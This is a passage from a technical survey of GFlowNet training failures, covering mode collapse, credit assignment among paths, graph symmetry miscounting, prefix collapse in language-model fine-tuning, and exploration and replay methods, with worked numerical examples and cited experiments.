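Whitammer and colleagues connected on-policy training to variational inference, a family of methods that fit a model to a target distribution by minimizing a divergence between the two. They proved that the on-policy semi-gradient for the forward policy is exactly twice the gradient of KL(P_F‖P*). This is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, the version with the sampler first. The proof holds the backward policy fixed and goes as follows:

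- The residual is δ = log(P_F/P*) + k, where k is the log of the estimated Z divided by the true Z, and is the same for every path. The semi-gradient is E[∇δ²] = 2·E[δ·∇log P_F].
- The average of ∇log P_F under P_F is zero, because Σ P_F·∇log P_F = Σ ∇P_F, which is the derivative of a sum that always equals 1. The constant k therefore drops out, and 2·E[log(P_F/P*)·∇log P_F] remains.
- Differentiating KL(P_F‖P*) = Σ P_F·log(P_F/P*) gives E[log(P_F/P*)·∇log P_F] + E[∇log P_F]. The last average is again zero, so the semi-gradient is twice this derivative.

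Because k drops out, the identity holds for any estimate of Z. In the four-mode example, supplying the true Z would reveal the collapse, since every visited path would have a residual of log 4. The collapse would remain, however, because a residual that is the same on every path produces no expected change in the policy. In on-policy training, the learned Z affects only the noise in the updates. Whitammer and colleagues show that log Z acts as a running average that training subtracts from the signal on each path, which reduces the variance of the gradient.

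Their Bayesian-network experiments are consistent with the identity. Minimizing the reverse divergence directly gave average Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.022, 0.125 and 0.306 at three, four and five nodes, close to the values for on-policy trajectory balance at each size.

The reverse divergence can stay low when modes are missing because it averages log(P_F/P*) over the sampler's own paths. A path that the sampler never produces adds nothing to the average, however large its reward. Even losing 999 equal modes out of 1,000 raises the divergence by only 6.9. The forward divergence, which puts the target first, penalizes missing modes heavily. But Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, point out that estimating it requires samples from the target, which are hard to obtain in the problems where people use these methods.

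If the policy can represent the target, the reverse divergence is minimized only when the policy matches it, so a collapsed sampler is never optimal. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) studies models that cannot represent the target because they treat every variable as independent. When the target has two well-separated components, the best such model can put most of its probability near one of them, so even perfect optimization can end in collapse. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds that training under the reverse divergence also tends toward collapse in a linear model that cannot split one starting mode into several. A GFlowNet with a large enough network does not have this limitation, so its collapse must come from the training process.

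Soletskyi and colleagues examined this kind of collapse with a target made of two Gaussian clouds, which held one third and two thirds of the probability. They fitted it with a normalizing flow, a neural model flexible enough to represent both clouds. The flow learned both when their centres were 5 standard deviations apart, but kept only one when they were 6.2 apart. In a simpler model with two movable Gaussians, either the weight of one Gaussian fell to zero or both moved to the same cloud. For the second case, they found a critical separation above which the collapsed state is stable. Training cannot leave that state even with exact gradients, and the starting point determines whether training reaches it.

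Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove a more favourable result for the case where every path has its own free parameter, the backward policy is fixed and averages are exact. In this setting, on-policy trajectory balance always narrows the gap between the most over-allocated path and the most under-allocated one. A collapsed sampler is therefore on a plateau, still improving but extremely slowly. Progress is slow because of the vanishing pull towards rare modes, and sampling slows it further because most batches contain no path to the missing mode.

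A neural policy fits neither model exactly. Each of its parameters affects many paths, so the guarantee for free parameters does not apply, and a stable collapsed state is possible. The training loss is close to zero both on a plateau and in a trap, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. More on-policy training would eventually help on a plateau, though perhaps only after millions of paths, but it would not help in a trap.

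## Wrong probabilities in regions already visited

A sampler can find every mode and still draw objects in the wrong proportions. Shen, Bengio and colleagues studied this error in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, using tasks small enough that every possible object can be listed. In one, the sampler builds eight-letter DNA strings, and the reward is the cube of the string's measured binding to SIX6, a human protein. Training drew 800,000 samples, an average of about twelve for each of the 65,536 possible strings, but the samples' average reward levelled off at 98.0 percent of its correct value. On PHO4, a similar task with ten-letter strings and a yeast protein, it levelled off at 78.3 percent.

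A correct sampler's average reward equals the average under the target, Σ R(x)²/Z, which is 41 on the four-cell grid. The sampler that favours poor cells averages 25, or 61 percent of the correct value. But the sampler that gives one mode 70 percent and the other 20 percent also averages 41, because the two modes have equal rewards. A low average therefore shows that too much probability lies on poor objects, but the measure is a weak check on the proportions among good ones.

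Shen and colleagues also cite the first GFlowNet paper, where the slope of log probability against log reward on the molecule task was 0.58 after training, when it should have been 1. With that slope, a molecule with ten times the reward appears only about four times as often. They attribute such errors partly to the untrained policy, which chooses almost evenly among its actions. A reward with a high exponent puts most of the target probability on a few rare objects, so training has to take probability away from a very large number of low-reward ones.

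### Dividing the credit among paths

A sampler that builds strings by adding letters at either end can reach a string of n letters by 2^(n−1) paths. If the backward policy is learned, training can divide the string's reward among these paths in many ways. The division does not matter at the optimum, but it can affect how the sampler generalizes during training. If two high-reward strings share a piece, a sampler that sends most of its flow through that piece will also tend to produce other strings that contain it.

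A uniform backward policy gives little credit to the piece of an object that is responsible for its reward. For example, an eight-letter string may owe its reward to one particular block of four letters. Every path to the string passes through exactly one of its five four-letter blocks. Removing letters from the two ends at random leads to the middle block with probability 6/16 and to each outermost block with probability 1/16. Averaged over the five possible positions, the important block receives a fifth of the reward. For a block of k letters in a string of n, the average share is 1/(n−k+1).

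Learning the backward policy does not reliably help. Shen and colleagues analysed a simplified version of trajectory balance in which every path has its own adjustable flow. Training picks paths in proportion to their current flow and then increases the flow on those paths, so early differences in flow tend to grow. The important block gains less flow than its rivals combined unless it already carries more than they do together.

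Their remedy, guided trajectory balance, lets the experimenter choose the division. A guide p(τ|x) gives the preferred share of each path to x, and the condition becomes

Z·P_F(τ) = R(x)·p(τ|x).

The guide's shares sum to 1 over the paths to x, so the three-line proof still applies. In practice, training fits the backward policy to the guide, then uses ordinary trajectory balance to fit the forward policy to that backward policy.

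The guide they tested favours pieces found in other good objects. At each step, it scores each possible next piece of x by the average reward of the other objects seen so far that contain that piece. Suppose the sampler is building ABCD and has reached B. If earlier strings containing BC averaged a reward of 9 and those containing AB averaged 1, the guide moves to BC with probability 0.9.

A second change, relative edge flows, gives the policy network the current state and one possible next state, and the network scores the pair. Dividing each pair's score by the sum over all possible next states gives the step probabilities. The usual policy network receives only the current state and outputs a score for each action. Relative edge flows take more computation and do not let the network represent more policies, but they may generalize better because the network can recognize a promising next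 state.

Shen and colleagues added the changes one after another, starting with prioritized replay, which is extra training on the best objects found earlier. Percentages in the table are final average rewards relative to the target. For methods that reached 100 percent, the table gives the number of training rounds needed. Bag is an artificial task with multisets of letters, while QM9 and sEH involve small molecules.

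| Method | Bag | SIX6 | PHO4 | QM9 | sEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 13,820 | 98.0% | 78.3% | 8,405 | 45,840 |
| + prioritized replay | 20,575 | 97.3% | 80.2% | 4,735 | 19,390 |
| + relative edge flows | 8,880 | 97.2% | 79.6% | 5,630 | 9,920 |
| + guide | 7,440 | 100% (4,560) | 73% | 98.5% | 5,570 |

The full combination was best on three tasks and worst on the other two. Relative edge flows roughly halved the time on sEH, although the three runs varied widely. The guide was the only addition that removed the shortfall on SIX6, but it lowered the average on PHO4, possibly because it overfitted to the objects seen so far. The experiments always combined the guide with the other two changes, so its effect alone is unknown.

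Poor division of credit also can't explain the whole shortfall. When the sampler could add letters only at the end of a SIX6 string, each string had a single path, so there was no credit to divide. Plain trajectory balance still stopped at 97.3 percent.

### Where an imbalance does the most damage

How much an error in one step matters depends on how much flow passes through it. The bounds come from da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* They start from a correct flow and send an extra amount δ through one state, leaving the flow to all other branches unchanged. Let D be the set of objects that the sampler can reach from that state, and π the target distribution. Then

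δ/(Z+δ) · (1 − π(D)) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(Z+δ) · (1 − smallest π(x) in D).

The fraction δ/(Z+δ) is the extra flow's share of the new total. TV is smallest when the extra flow spreads over D in proportion to the rewards, and largest when it all goes to the least likely object in D.

A tree that branches in two at each of ten steps ends in 1,024 objects. If each object has a reward of 1, doubling the flow into one of the first two branches adds 512 units and gives a TV between 0.17 and 0.33. Doubling the flow into a single object at the last step adds one unit and gives a TV of only 0.001. Both errors add the same amount to the loss, because the detailed balance residual on the faulty step is log 2 in each case.

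Da Silva and colleagues conclude that errors near the start can do more damage. This holds for errors of the same relative size, as in the example, but not for the same amount of extra flow, since adding all 512 units to one object at the last step would also give a TV of 0.33.

They used the analysis to motivate a weighted version of detailed balance. It divides each step's squared residual by the number of objects reachable from the next state, so early steps count for less. The aim was to stop the early steps, which had the largest losses on some tasks, from dominating training. TV fell faster than with the ordinary loss on evolutionary trees and sets, and about as fast on sequences and the hypergrid. They describe the weights as a heuristic, and the gains do not directly test the bounds.

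### Actions that a network cannot tell apart

Some imbalances remain however long training lasts, because the network cannot represent the correct policy. Samplers that build graphs often use a graph neural network, which starts with a description of each node and repeatedly updates it from the descriptions of the node's neighbours. Two nodes end up with the same description if they have the same label and their neighbours' descriptions match at every round. The network cannot distinguish nodes that the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a classical method for comparing graphs, fails to distinguish. If the policy scores a new edge from the descriptions of its two ends, it must give equal probability to any two edges whose ends have matching descriptions.

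Da Silva and colleagues built counterexamples from unlabelled graphs with eight nodes and three neighbours per node, such as a cube with its corners as nodes. Every corner starts with the same description and has three identical neighbours, so the descriptions stay identical after any number of rounds. The sampler then adds one edge, either a diagonal across a face or a long diagonal through the middle. These edges produce different graphs, since only the face diagonal creates triangles, but the network gives each choice a probability of 0.5.

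In da Silva and colleagues' experiment, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.9, so each probability is wrong by 0.4 and TV is 0.4. They report that the error stayed at 0.4 throughout training on four examples of this kind. Unlike mode collapse, this fault is visible in the loss. The best estimate of Z is 0.6, which leaves residuals of +1.1 and −1.1 and a loss of 1.2 that further training cannot reduce.

They prove that the same problem occurs whenever the state graph is a tree and two actions that the network cannot distinguish lead to branches with different total rewards. They also prove that a graph neural network can approximate any target when the objects being built are themselves trees and grow one edge at a time. Node labels should make indistinguishable actions less common, since atoms of different elements start with different descriptions.

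Their solution gives the policy a description of the graph that each action would produce, much as relative edge flows do. If the new edge is a face diagonal of the cube, two corners are adjacent to both of its ends, but if it is a long diagonal, none are. The network can detect this difference, and in the experiments the modified sampler learned the target. The method fails only when the network can't distinguish the resulting graphs either.

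### Counting the same step more than once

A sampler can also reach zero loss on every path and still have the wrong distribution if the program miscounts the ways to take a step. Renumbering a molecule's atoms does not change the molecule, so two actions can lead to the same state, and their probabilities should then be added. Many programs instead treat each action as a separate step, because checking whether two graphs are the same takes a lot of computation.

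Suppose a sampler builds trees by attaching one new node at a time and stops at four nodes. After three nodes, the tree is always a path with two ends and a centre. Attaching the fourth node to either end gives a longer path, and attaching it to the centre gives a star. Both trees have a reward of 1.

| | Path | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to add the fourth node | 2 | 1 |
| Ways to remove a node again | 2 | 3 |
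| Symmetries | 2 | 6 |
| Correct probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after uncorrected training | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A symmetry is a rearrangement of a graph's nodes that leaves all connections the same, and leaving every node in place counts as one. Suppose the backward policy chooses evenly among the possible removals. Balance then requires each action's probability to be proportional to the reward divided by the number of removals. This ratio is 1/2 for each of the two actions that make a path and 1/3 for the one that makes a star. The total is 1 for the path and 1/3 for the star, so the path appears three times as often. Every residual is zero, and more exploration would not help.

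Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, show that building graphs node by node generally favours less symmetric ones. In effect, the sampler divides each reward by the graph's number of symmetries, so a molecule with four symmetries would appear a quarter as often as an asymmetric one with the same reward. They report that over half the molecules in ZINC250k, a standard data set, have more than one symmetry, and that 18 percent have at least four. When a sampler assembles molecules from larger fragments, it favours symmetric fragments instead.

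*Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) proposes correcting this by finding all equivalent actions at every step and summing their probabilities. Kim and colleagues found that multiplying the final reward by the finished object's number of symmetries is enough. They prove that, for each type of step, the ratio of equivalent additions to equivalent removals equals the ratio of symmetries before the step to symmetries after it. In the example, this ratio is 2/2 for the path and 1/3, or 2/6, for the star. When the ratios are multiplied along a complete construction, the intermediate counts cancel, so only the finished object's symmetries matter. With corrected rewards of 2 and 6, the path and the star each appear half the time. Building from fragments requires a different formula.

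### Shared beginnings in language models

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each text has only one path and its flow is fully determined. Training can still assign credit wrongly, as Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) found when they fine-tuned language models with GFlowNet losses. Their paper, *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, describes two failures. In prefix collapse, many different outputs share nearly the same opening tokens (the prefix). In length bias, outputs are systematically too short or too long.

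They trace the problem first to the reward, which arrives only at the end of the text. Trajectory balance applies one residual to the whole text, so it gives a noisy signal about which early tokens were good choices. A few high-reward texts dominate the updates, and training reinforces the openings those texts share while the model gets little practice with others. Replaying the best texts found so far strengthens this effect.

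Subtrajectory balance gives more frequent feedback, but the residual for each stretch of text includes the probability of stopping at both ends, so the model can reduce many residuals at once by changing those probabilities instead of learning to choose better tokens. On a task of writing arithmetic expressions equal to 24, the model's average log probability of stopping at the point where it stopped fell to about −80, and only 23 percent of its outputs were correct. When Wang and colleagues used only stretches that began at the start of the text and restored the learned Z, accuracy rose to 99.9 percent, which supports this explanation.

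Their new loss, RapTB, keeps trajectory balance and adds a term for each prefix. Let δ_k be the residual the text would have if it stopped after k tokens. The added term uses δ_k − δ_0, in which Z cancels. It also replaces the prefix's task score with a target that combines the highest score later in the same text with a smoothed average that gives distant positions less weight. If a prefix scores 0.2 but its continuation reaches 0.8, the prefix gets credit for much of the higher score. During training, the added term can change the token probabilities but not the stopping probabilities. Without this restriction, average length on a molecule task fell from 6.1 tokens to 3.4.

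The added term that gives extra credit is positive even for a correct sampler, so minimizing the combined loss generally does not produce the target distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that the remaining trajectory balance loss is at most the term's weight times its value for a correct sampler. The error is therefore guaranteed to disappear only as that weight goes to zero.

When generating molecules written as text with up to 15 tokens, models trained with trajectory balance produced valid outputs of five tokens or fewer 86 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for RapTB. The most common prefix accounted for 30 percent of outputs with trajectory balance and 8 percent with RapTB, averaged across prefix lengths. Overall chemical diversity was nearly the same, at 0.813 with trajectory balance and 0.810 with RapTB. RapTB's outputs therefore branched earlier and ran longer, but the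 figures don't show how much closer the sampler came to its target, because the correct distribution of lengths is unknown here.

The arithmetic task is a better test because Wang and colleagues could list every correct expression. Their coverage figures imply a total of roughly 6,400. With standard replay, trajectory balance produced about 5 different correct expressions and RapTB about 247. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(target ‖ model) fell from 11.4 with trajectory balance to 4.5 with RapTB. Plain trajectory balance improved even more with a more varied replay buffer (the store of earlier samples used in training), producing 642 correct expressions.

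They also filled the buffer from the complete list of correct expressions, so training no longer depended on finding them. Trajectory balance then produced 5,198 different correct expressions and RapTB 5,221, with divergences of 0.066 and 0.056 respectively. Most of the collapse on this task therefore came from the narrow range of texts used in training. Better credit for early tokens helped most when that range was narrow, and only slightly once the training data covered the solutions.

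## Random exploration and the effect of off-policy data

A sampler that trains on its own paths rarely corrects its errors on modes it rarely visits. The obvious remedy is to add paths from other sources, which the full-support theorem allows. The simplest methods keep a single sampler and make its training paths more random. How much they help depends on how far the missing modes are from those already found, and the added paths can distort what the network learns.

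### Random actions

The standard method is ε-noise. At each step, the program follows the forward policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the available actions at random:

π(s′|s) = (1 − ε)·P_F(s′|s) + ε / (number of actions at s).

Every action now has a minimum probability, however far the policy has collapsed. But this minimum applies to each step separately, and reaching a distant mode takes many unlikely steps in a row. Suppose there are two actions at each step, the policy always chooses the first, and reaching a missing mode requires choosing the second k times in a row. With ε = 0.1, the second action has probability 0.05 at each step, so a path reaches the mode with probability 0.05^k. The table compares this with a version that decides once per path whether to act randomly, so that a tenth of the paths are random throughout and the rest follow the policy.

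| Steps to the mode | Random choice at each step | Random choice once per path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 320 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 10,000 |

At five steps, a path under ordinary ε-noise reaches the mode with probability about 3×10^−7, so a run of a million paths has only a 27 percent chance of reaching it. The per-path mixture, which Dall'Antonia and colleagues use for their theoretical analysis in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, does far better at this distance. It still fails on the 128×128 hypergrid, where a random policy almost never makes the 96 moves to the next corner region.

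The calculation assumes that the sampler learns nothing from incomplete detours. But on the 100-state chain, intermediate rewards gradually drew the sampler towards the far end, and ε-noise can benefit from the same effect. ε-noise does worst where the reward between modes is close to zero.

A larger ε makes detours more likely but spoils more of the ordinary paths. With ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, only one path in 38,000 has no random action. If one wrong step ruins an object, nearly all the training data then comes from poor objects. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, describes the usual compromise of starting at ε = 1 and lowering it to almost zero during training. Most of the exploration then happens before the policy has had time to collapse, but little exploration remains to recover a mode that the sampler loses later.

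*Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (Rector-Brooks, Madan and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic search to find the best ε on a 64×64 grid, which was about 0.005. At that value, a path of 60 steps has a 26 percent chance of containing any random action, so training was nearly on-policy. The score may have favoured a small ε. It compared the target with the last 200,000 objects sampled during training, random actions included, so a larger ε could have worsened the score even if it had produced a better forward policy.

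### Flattening the policy or the reward

Tempering raises each action's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of T = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.91 and 0.09. The probability of taking five unlikely steps in a row is then 6×10^−6, about nine times as high as with ε = 0.1.

Unlike ε-noise, tempering sets no minimum probability for an action. If the policy gives each of the five steps a probability of one in a million, T = 2 raises it to about one in a thousand per step, or 10^−15 for all five. Tempering therefore suits a policy that still gives the alternatives reasonable probability, while ε-noise is better when that probability is close to zero. Rector-Brooks and colleagues again found values close to on-policy training, with T at 1.05 on the grid and 1.1 on bit sequences. At T = 1.1, a one-in-a-million action becomes only about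 three times as likely.

The experimenter can also flatten the reward early in training by using a small exponent β, then raise β later. On the 128×128 hypergrid with R0 = 0.0001, a high-reward cell has 25,000 times the reward of a cell between the corners. At β = 0.25 the ratio is 13, and the cells outside the corner regions hold 25 percent of the total reward, compared with 0.04 percent at β = 1. Crossing between corners is then about as easy as on the standard grid with R0 = 0.1.

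Because β sets the target, the sampler is correct only if training finishes at the intended exponent. As β rises, training has to remove probability from the gap without cutting off the far corners, and raising β too fast can restart the feedback loop. Flattening is also inefficient when poor objects vastly outnumber good ones, because the poor objects then receive nearly all the probability. It doesn't help when the reward between modes is exactly zero, since zero raised to any positive power is zero.

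In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues trace the use of flattened rewards to simulated annealing, an optimization method that starts with a flattened objective and gradually sharpens it. They apply a fixed exponent to a separate exploring sampler, so their experiments support flattening in general but don't test a changing exponent on the main sampler.

### Thompson sampling

With ε-noise, a five-step detour requires a random deviation at each of the five steps. Thompson sampling, a method from the study of gambling problems with uncertain payoffs, makes only one random choice per path. It keeps several plausible models of the problem, picks one at random, and acts as if that model were true until the path ends.

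Rector-Brooks and colleagues adapted this to GFlowNets by giving the policy network K final layers, or heads. Each head defines a complete forward policy, but all the heads share the earlier layers and a single backward policy. Each round of training goes as follows:

- The program picks a head at random and samples a whole path from it.
- For every head, it tosses a biased coin to decide whether that head trains on the path.
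- It adds up the trajectory balance losses of the selected heads and updates the network.

The coin tosses give the heads different training data, so they should disagree most where data is scarce. To keep them disagreeing in unvisited regions, the program also adds the output of a small, fixed random network to the policy's scores.

Suppose one head in 100 assigns probability 0.9 to the neglected action at each step. The program picks that head 1 percent of the time, and the head completes the five-step detour 59 percent of the time, so about one path in 170 reaches the missing mode. That is about 19,000 times more often than with ε-noise. The advantage disappears if no head assigns high probability to the detour, which can easily happen because the heads share most of their parameters and much of their data.

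With separate backward policies the heads would be learning different solutions, and on the grid this slowed training and left a larger error.

In the 2023 experiments, Thompson sampling converged faster than on-policy training, ε-noise and tempering on the 64×64 grid. On bit sequences of length 120, it found 60 percent more modes than any of the three, using about 15 percent more computing time. The mode count does not measure the proportions in which modes are sampled, and the grid score again came from objects sampled during training. Rector-Brooks and colleagues also replaced the usual corner rewards with a pattern of many overlapping waves, so that a network could not easily generalize from the reward. The grid result is therefore weak evidence about modes separated by a wide gap.

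In *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025) returned to the corner rewards with a simplified version of the algorithm that had no coin tosses and trained each head only on the paths it produced. With R0 = 0.001, both this version and on-policy training struggled to find the four modes within 16,000 paths on an 8×8 grid and 32,000 paths on a 16×16 grid. On a four-dimensional grid of side 16, the simplified version found more modes than on-policy training. Since each head learned from only a fraction of the paths, the poor results on small budgets may not apply to the original algorithm.

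Muhammad and Lahlou's own method replaces the heads with an epinet, a small additional network whose output depends on random numbers. Their enhanced version, which picks at random from a set of fixed random networks, found all four modes on both small grids. They also tested larger grids with R0 = 0.00001 and 200,000 paths, using detailed balance. The table converts their distances to TV on the assumption that the distances, like those of Malek and colleagues, are averages over cells.

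| Grid | On-policy | Epinet | Enhanced epinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 128×128 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Muhammad and Lahlou correctly describe the enhanced version as the better approximation, but its TV of 0.75 on the 128×128 grid is again what one would expect from a sampler that had found only one corner.

### Novelty bonuses

*Generative Augmented Flow Networks* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2022) studies a grid where three corner cells have a reward of 1 and every other cell has 0. Flattening the reward does not help here, and an ordinary GFlowNet became trapped in a subset of the modes. The paper adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to imitate the output of a second network with fixed random parameters. The imitation error is large for a new state and shrinks as training revisits that state or visits similar ones.

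They tried two places for the bonus. The edge-based version adds it to the individual steps:

Z·P_F(τ) = R(x) · Π [P_B(s|s′) + r(s→s′)/F(s′)],

where F(s′) is the flow through state s′ and the product runs over the steps of the path. This found more modes than ordinary training, but not all of them. Pan and colleagues suspected that its exploration was too local. The formula supports them, because the reward multiplies the whole product and a path to an object with zero reward gains nothing, however new its states are. The bonus mostly encourages new routes to objects that already have a reward.

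The state-based version adds the bonuses along the path to the final reward:

Z·P_F(τ) = [R(x) + Σ r] · P_B(τ|x).

The sampler now assigns probability to unfamiliar objects even if their reward is zero, so it explores more widely. Pan and colleagues found that this version converged more slowly and had a large bias. Even small bonuses can add up to a large bias. On a 128×128 grid, if the bonuses on every path still add up to 0.001, they total 16.4 over all 16,384 cells, while the true rewards total 3. A perfectly balanced sampler would then reach the three goals only 15 percent of the time.

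Pan and colleagues therefore combined the two versions and proved that the combination is unbiased in the limit. This fits the bonus, because the imitation error should fade as states become familiar. In a very large space, however, most states never become familiar. On the 120-bit sequences, Rector-Brooks and colleagues found far fewer modes with this method than with Thompson sampling, and concluded that the bonus had led training into unhelpful regions. Later methods give the bonus to a second sampler, which leaves the main sampler's target unchanged.

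### How off-policy data biases a limited network

Younis and colleagues add two conditions to the common claim that GFlowNets can learn from any data: the training distribution must have full support, and the model must be able to reach zero loss. A network that cannot reach zero loss has to trade accuracy on some objects for accuracy on others, and the training data determines that trade-off.

Consider three objects, a, b and c, with rewards of 4, 1 and 5. Suppose the network cannot tell a from b and must give both the same fitted reward v, while it can fit c exactly. If a fraction w of the training samples from this pair are a, the loss on the pair is

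w·(log v − log 4)² + (1 − w)·(log v − log 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives log v = w·log 4, so v = 4^w, the weighted geometric mean of the two rewards. The sampler gives the pair a total share of 2v/(2v + 5), whereas the correct share is (4 + 1)/10, or 0.50.

| Training samples from the pair | Fitted value v | Share of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a, 90% b | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| 50% a, 50% b (on-policy) | 2.00 | 0.44 |
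| 80% a, 20% b (drawn from the target) | 3.03 | 0.55 |
| 90% a, 10% b | 3.48 | 0.58 |

On-policy training draws a and b equally often, because the sampler gives them the same probability, and it learns too small a share for the pair. Training on perfect samples from the target gives too large a share. To get the correct share, about 66 percent of the draws from the pair would have to be a, which nobody could know without already knowing the rewards. Off-policy data therefore changes the direction and size of an error that on-policy training also makes. Reweighting off-policy data to imitate on-policy data would bring the share to 0.44, not 0.50.

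If the network can distinguish a from b, it fits 4 and 1 exactly and the bias vanishes. The proportions in the data then affect only the speed of learning. The cube in the experiments of da Silva and colleagues is a real case of two choices that a network must treat alike. A large network with suitable inputs should have few such cases at the optimum, but it may have a similar bias early in training, before it has learned to separate the objects.

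### Testing the claim that any data will do

Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, tested how sensitive these networks are to their training data. They used the space of all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, which is small enough to list in full, and defined three rewards of increasing difficulty. The counting reward depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. The neighbours reward depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour. The cliques reward depends on groups of four fully connected nodes in which at least three share a colour.

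The offline experiments compared five ways of choosing finished graphs from a data set: uniformly, or in proportion to the reward, the sampler's current probability, its absolute error or its squared log error. A path to each chosen graph was sampled by taking the graph apart at random. Training used subtrajectory balance, a uniform backward policy and three random seeds.

Even when Atanackovic and Bengio made every graph available for training, the speed of convergence depended on how they sampled the graphs, and some sampling methods failed badly. The best method varied by task. Uniform and reward-proportional sampling usually did best on the counting task, but not always on the other two. When they held back 10 percent of the graphs, the terminal distribution converged poorly on all three tasks under every sampling method.

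A second experiment varied the distance from on-policy training gradually. At each step, the behaviour policy mixed the forward policy with another policy that reaches every graph equally often:

P_α = (1 − α)·P_F + α·P_uniform.

On the two harder tasks, even a small α could worsen the terminal distribution, while small changes did little harm on the counting task. This test differs from ε-noise because the added policy is uniform over finished graphs rather than over actions.

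The sampler's implied reward, F(s)·P_F(stop|s), still stayed close to the true reward under all the offline distributions. In the mixing experiment, it was most accurate at α = 1, where the terminal distribution was poor. One likely reason is that subtrajectory balance includes a residual for the final step alone, which fits this quantity directly to the reward. The terminal probability also depends on every earlier step, so small errors multiply. If the probability of each of 20 steps is 5 percent too low, the probability of the finished graph is 64 percent too low.

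The same gap appears in the rankings of held-back graphs. Offline trajectory balance ranked them well overall, with rank correlations (1 is a perfect match) of 0.88 on cliques, 0.96 on neighbours and 0.95 on counting. Its results were less even at the very top. On counting, the seven best held-back graphs had an average rank of 63, whereas a perfect model would give them an average of 3.

A sampler can also rank graphs well but give them the wrong total probability. As the training set grew, the sampler gave more of its probability to held-out graphs with high rewards, leaving fairly little for the training graphs. Atanackovic and Bengio attribute this to Z being unconstrained, which also allowed the four-cell sampler to put its leftover probability on low-reward cells.

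Limited network capacity probably does not explain these failures. When Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks to copy the correct forward policy directly, with 10 percent of the graphs held out, the networks recovered the target fairly well. The difficulty therefore seems to be in learning that policy with a GFlowNet loss and off-policy paths. In the experiments with every graph available, uniform sampling met the full-support condition, so the results are consistent with the theorem but contradict the stronger belief that meeting its conditions makes the choice of data harmless.

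The evidence has limits. On a 64×64 grid and on bit strings of up to 15 bits, offline training converged even with 10 percent of the objects held back. Atanackovic and Bengio suggest that these tasks may be easier. Their error measures also weight rare objects heavily. One averages the error in log probability over all graphs, so a low-reward graph counts as much as a high-reward one. The other is described as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the simplified formula in the paper's appendix is half the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, which has no upper limit. A bad score on either measure does not necessarily mean that the sampler lost a mode.

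Theoretical results give on-policy training only limited support. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) argues that it becomes more efficient as the sampler approaches the target, and that the final solution can depend on the order of the training paths as well as on which paths they are. Krichel and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, prove that a small loss L on the sampler's own paths limits the loss under the target, provided that Z is known and no path's loss exceeds some maximum M:

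loss under the target ≤ (M/√2)·L^(1/4) + L.

The fourth root makes this a weak guarantee. If M is 150, which corresponds to a residual of about −12, L must fall below 10^−8 before the bound drops below 1.

More recent experiments also suggest that the source of the data matters. In the 2026 experiments of Dall'Antonia and colleagues, ordinary trajectory balance still had an estimated TV of 0.639 on Rings after 2,600 updates, although the correct distribution is the solution to its loss. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) trained GFlowNets on fixed sets of hypergrid paths, without new sampling. The paths came from a well-trained sampler, one trained for half as long as it needed, or a bad one. The paper's own method, which does more than train directly on the recorded paths, had a clear advantage in accuracy when the data came from the bad sampler. This room for improvement suggests that GFlowNets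 do not learn equally well from all data.

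## Replay buffers and local search

Random actions, tempering and Thompson sampling change how a sampler draws new paths, while replay buffers and local search make more use of objects it has already found. A replay buffer stores earlier samples for further training, and local search alters good samples to find others nearby. Both methods concentrate training on known regions, which helps correct the probabilities there but does much less to find distant modes.

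### How a replay buffer works

Each round of training with a replay buffer goes as follows:

- The program samples new paths from the forward policy, often with some random actions, and calculates the reward of each finished object.
- It adds the results to the buffer and discards some items if the buffer is full.
- It picks a batch of stored items and trains on them, usually together with the new paths.

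A replay buffer can store complete paths or only finished objects and their rewards. Vemgal, Lau and Precup (2023) stored paths in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer*. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen and colleagues stored objects and used the backward policy to draw a new path to each one. For example, suppose the buffer holds the string GAT, and the sampler can add letters at either end. The backward policy might remove T, then G, then A. Reversing these steps gives the path A, GA, GAT, even if the sampler first built the string as T, AT, GAT.

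The program draws a new path to a stored object from the backward policy and calculates the residual on it with the current policies, so an old object still gives a valid training signal. It reuses the stored reward, which saves time if the reward comes from a slow simulation. Drawing new paths also corrects the forward policy on routes it neglects, because the backward policy determines how often each path appears.

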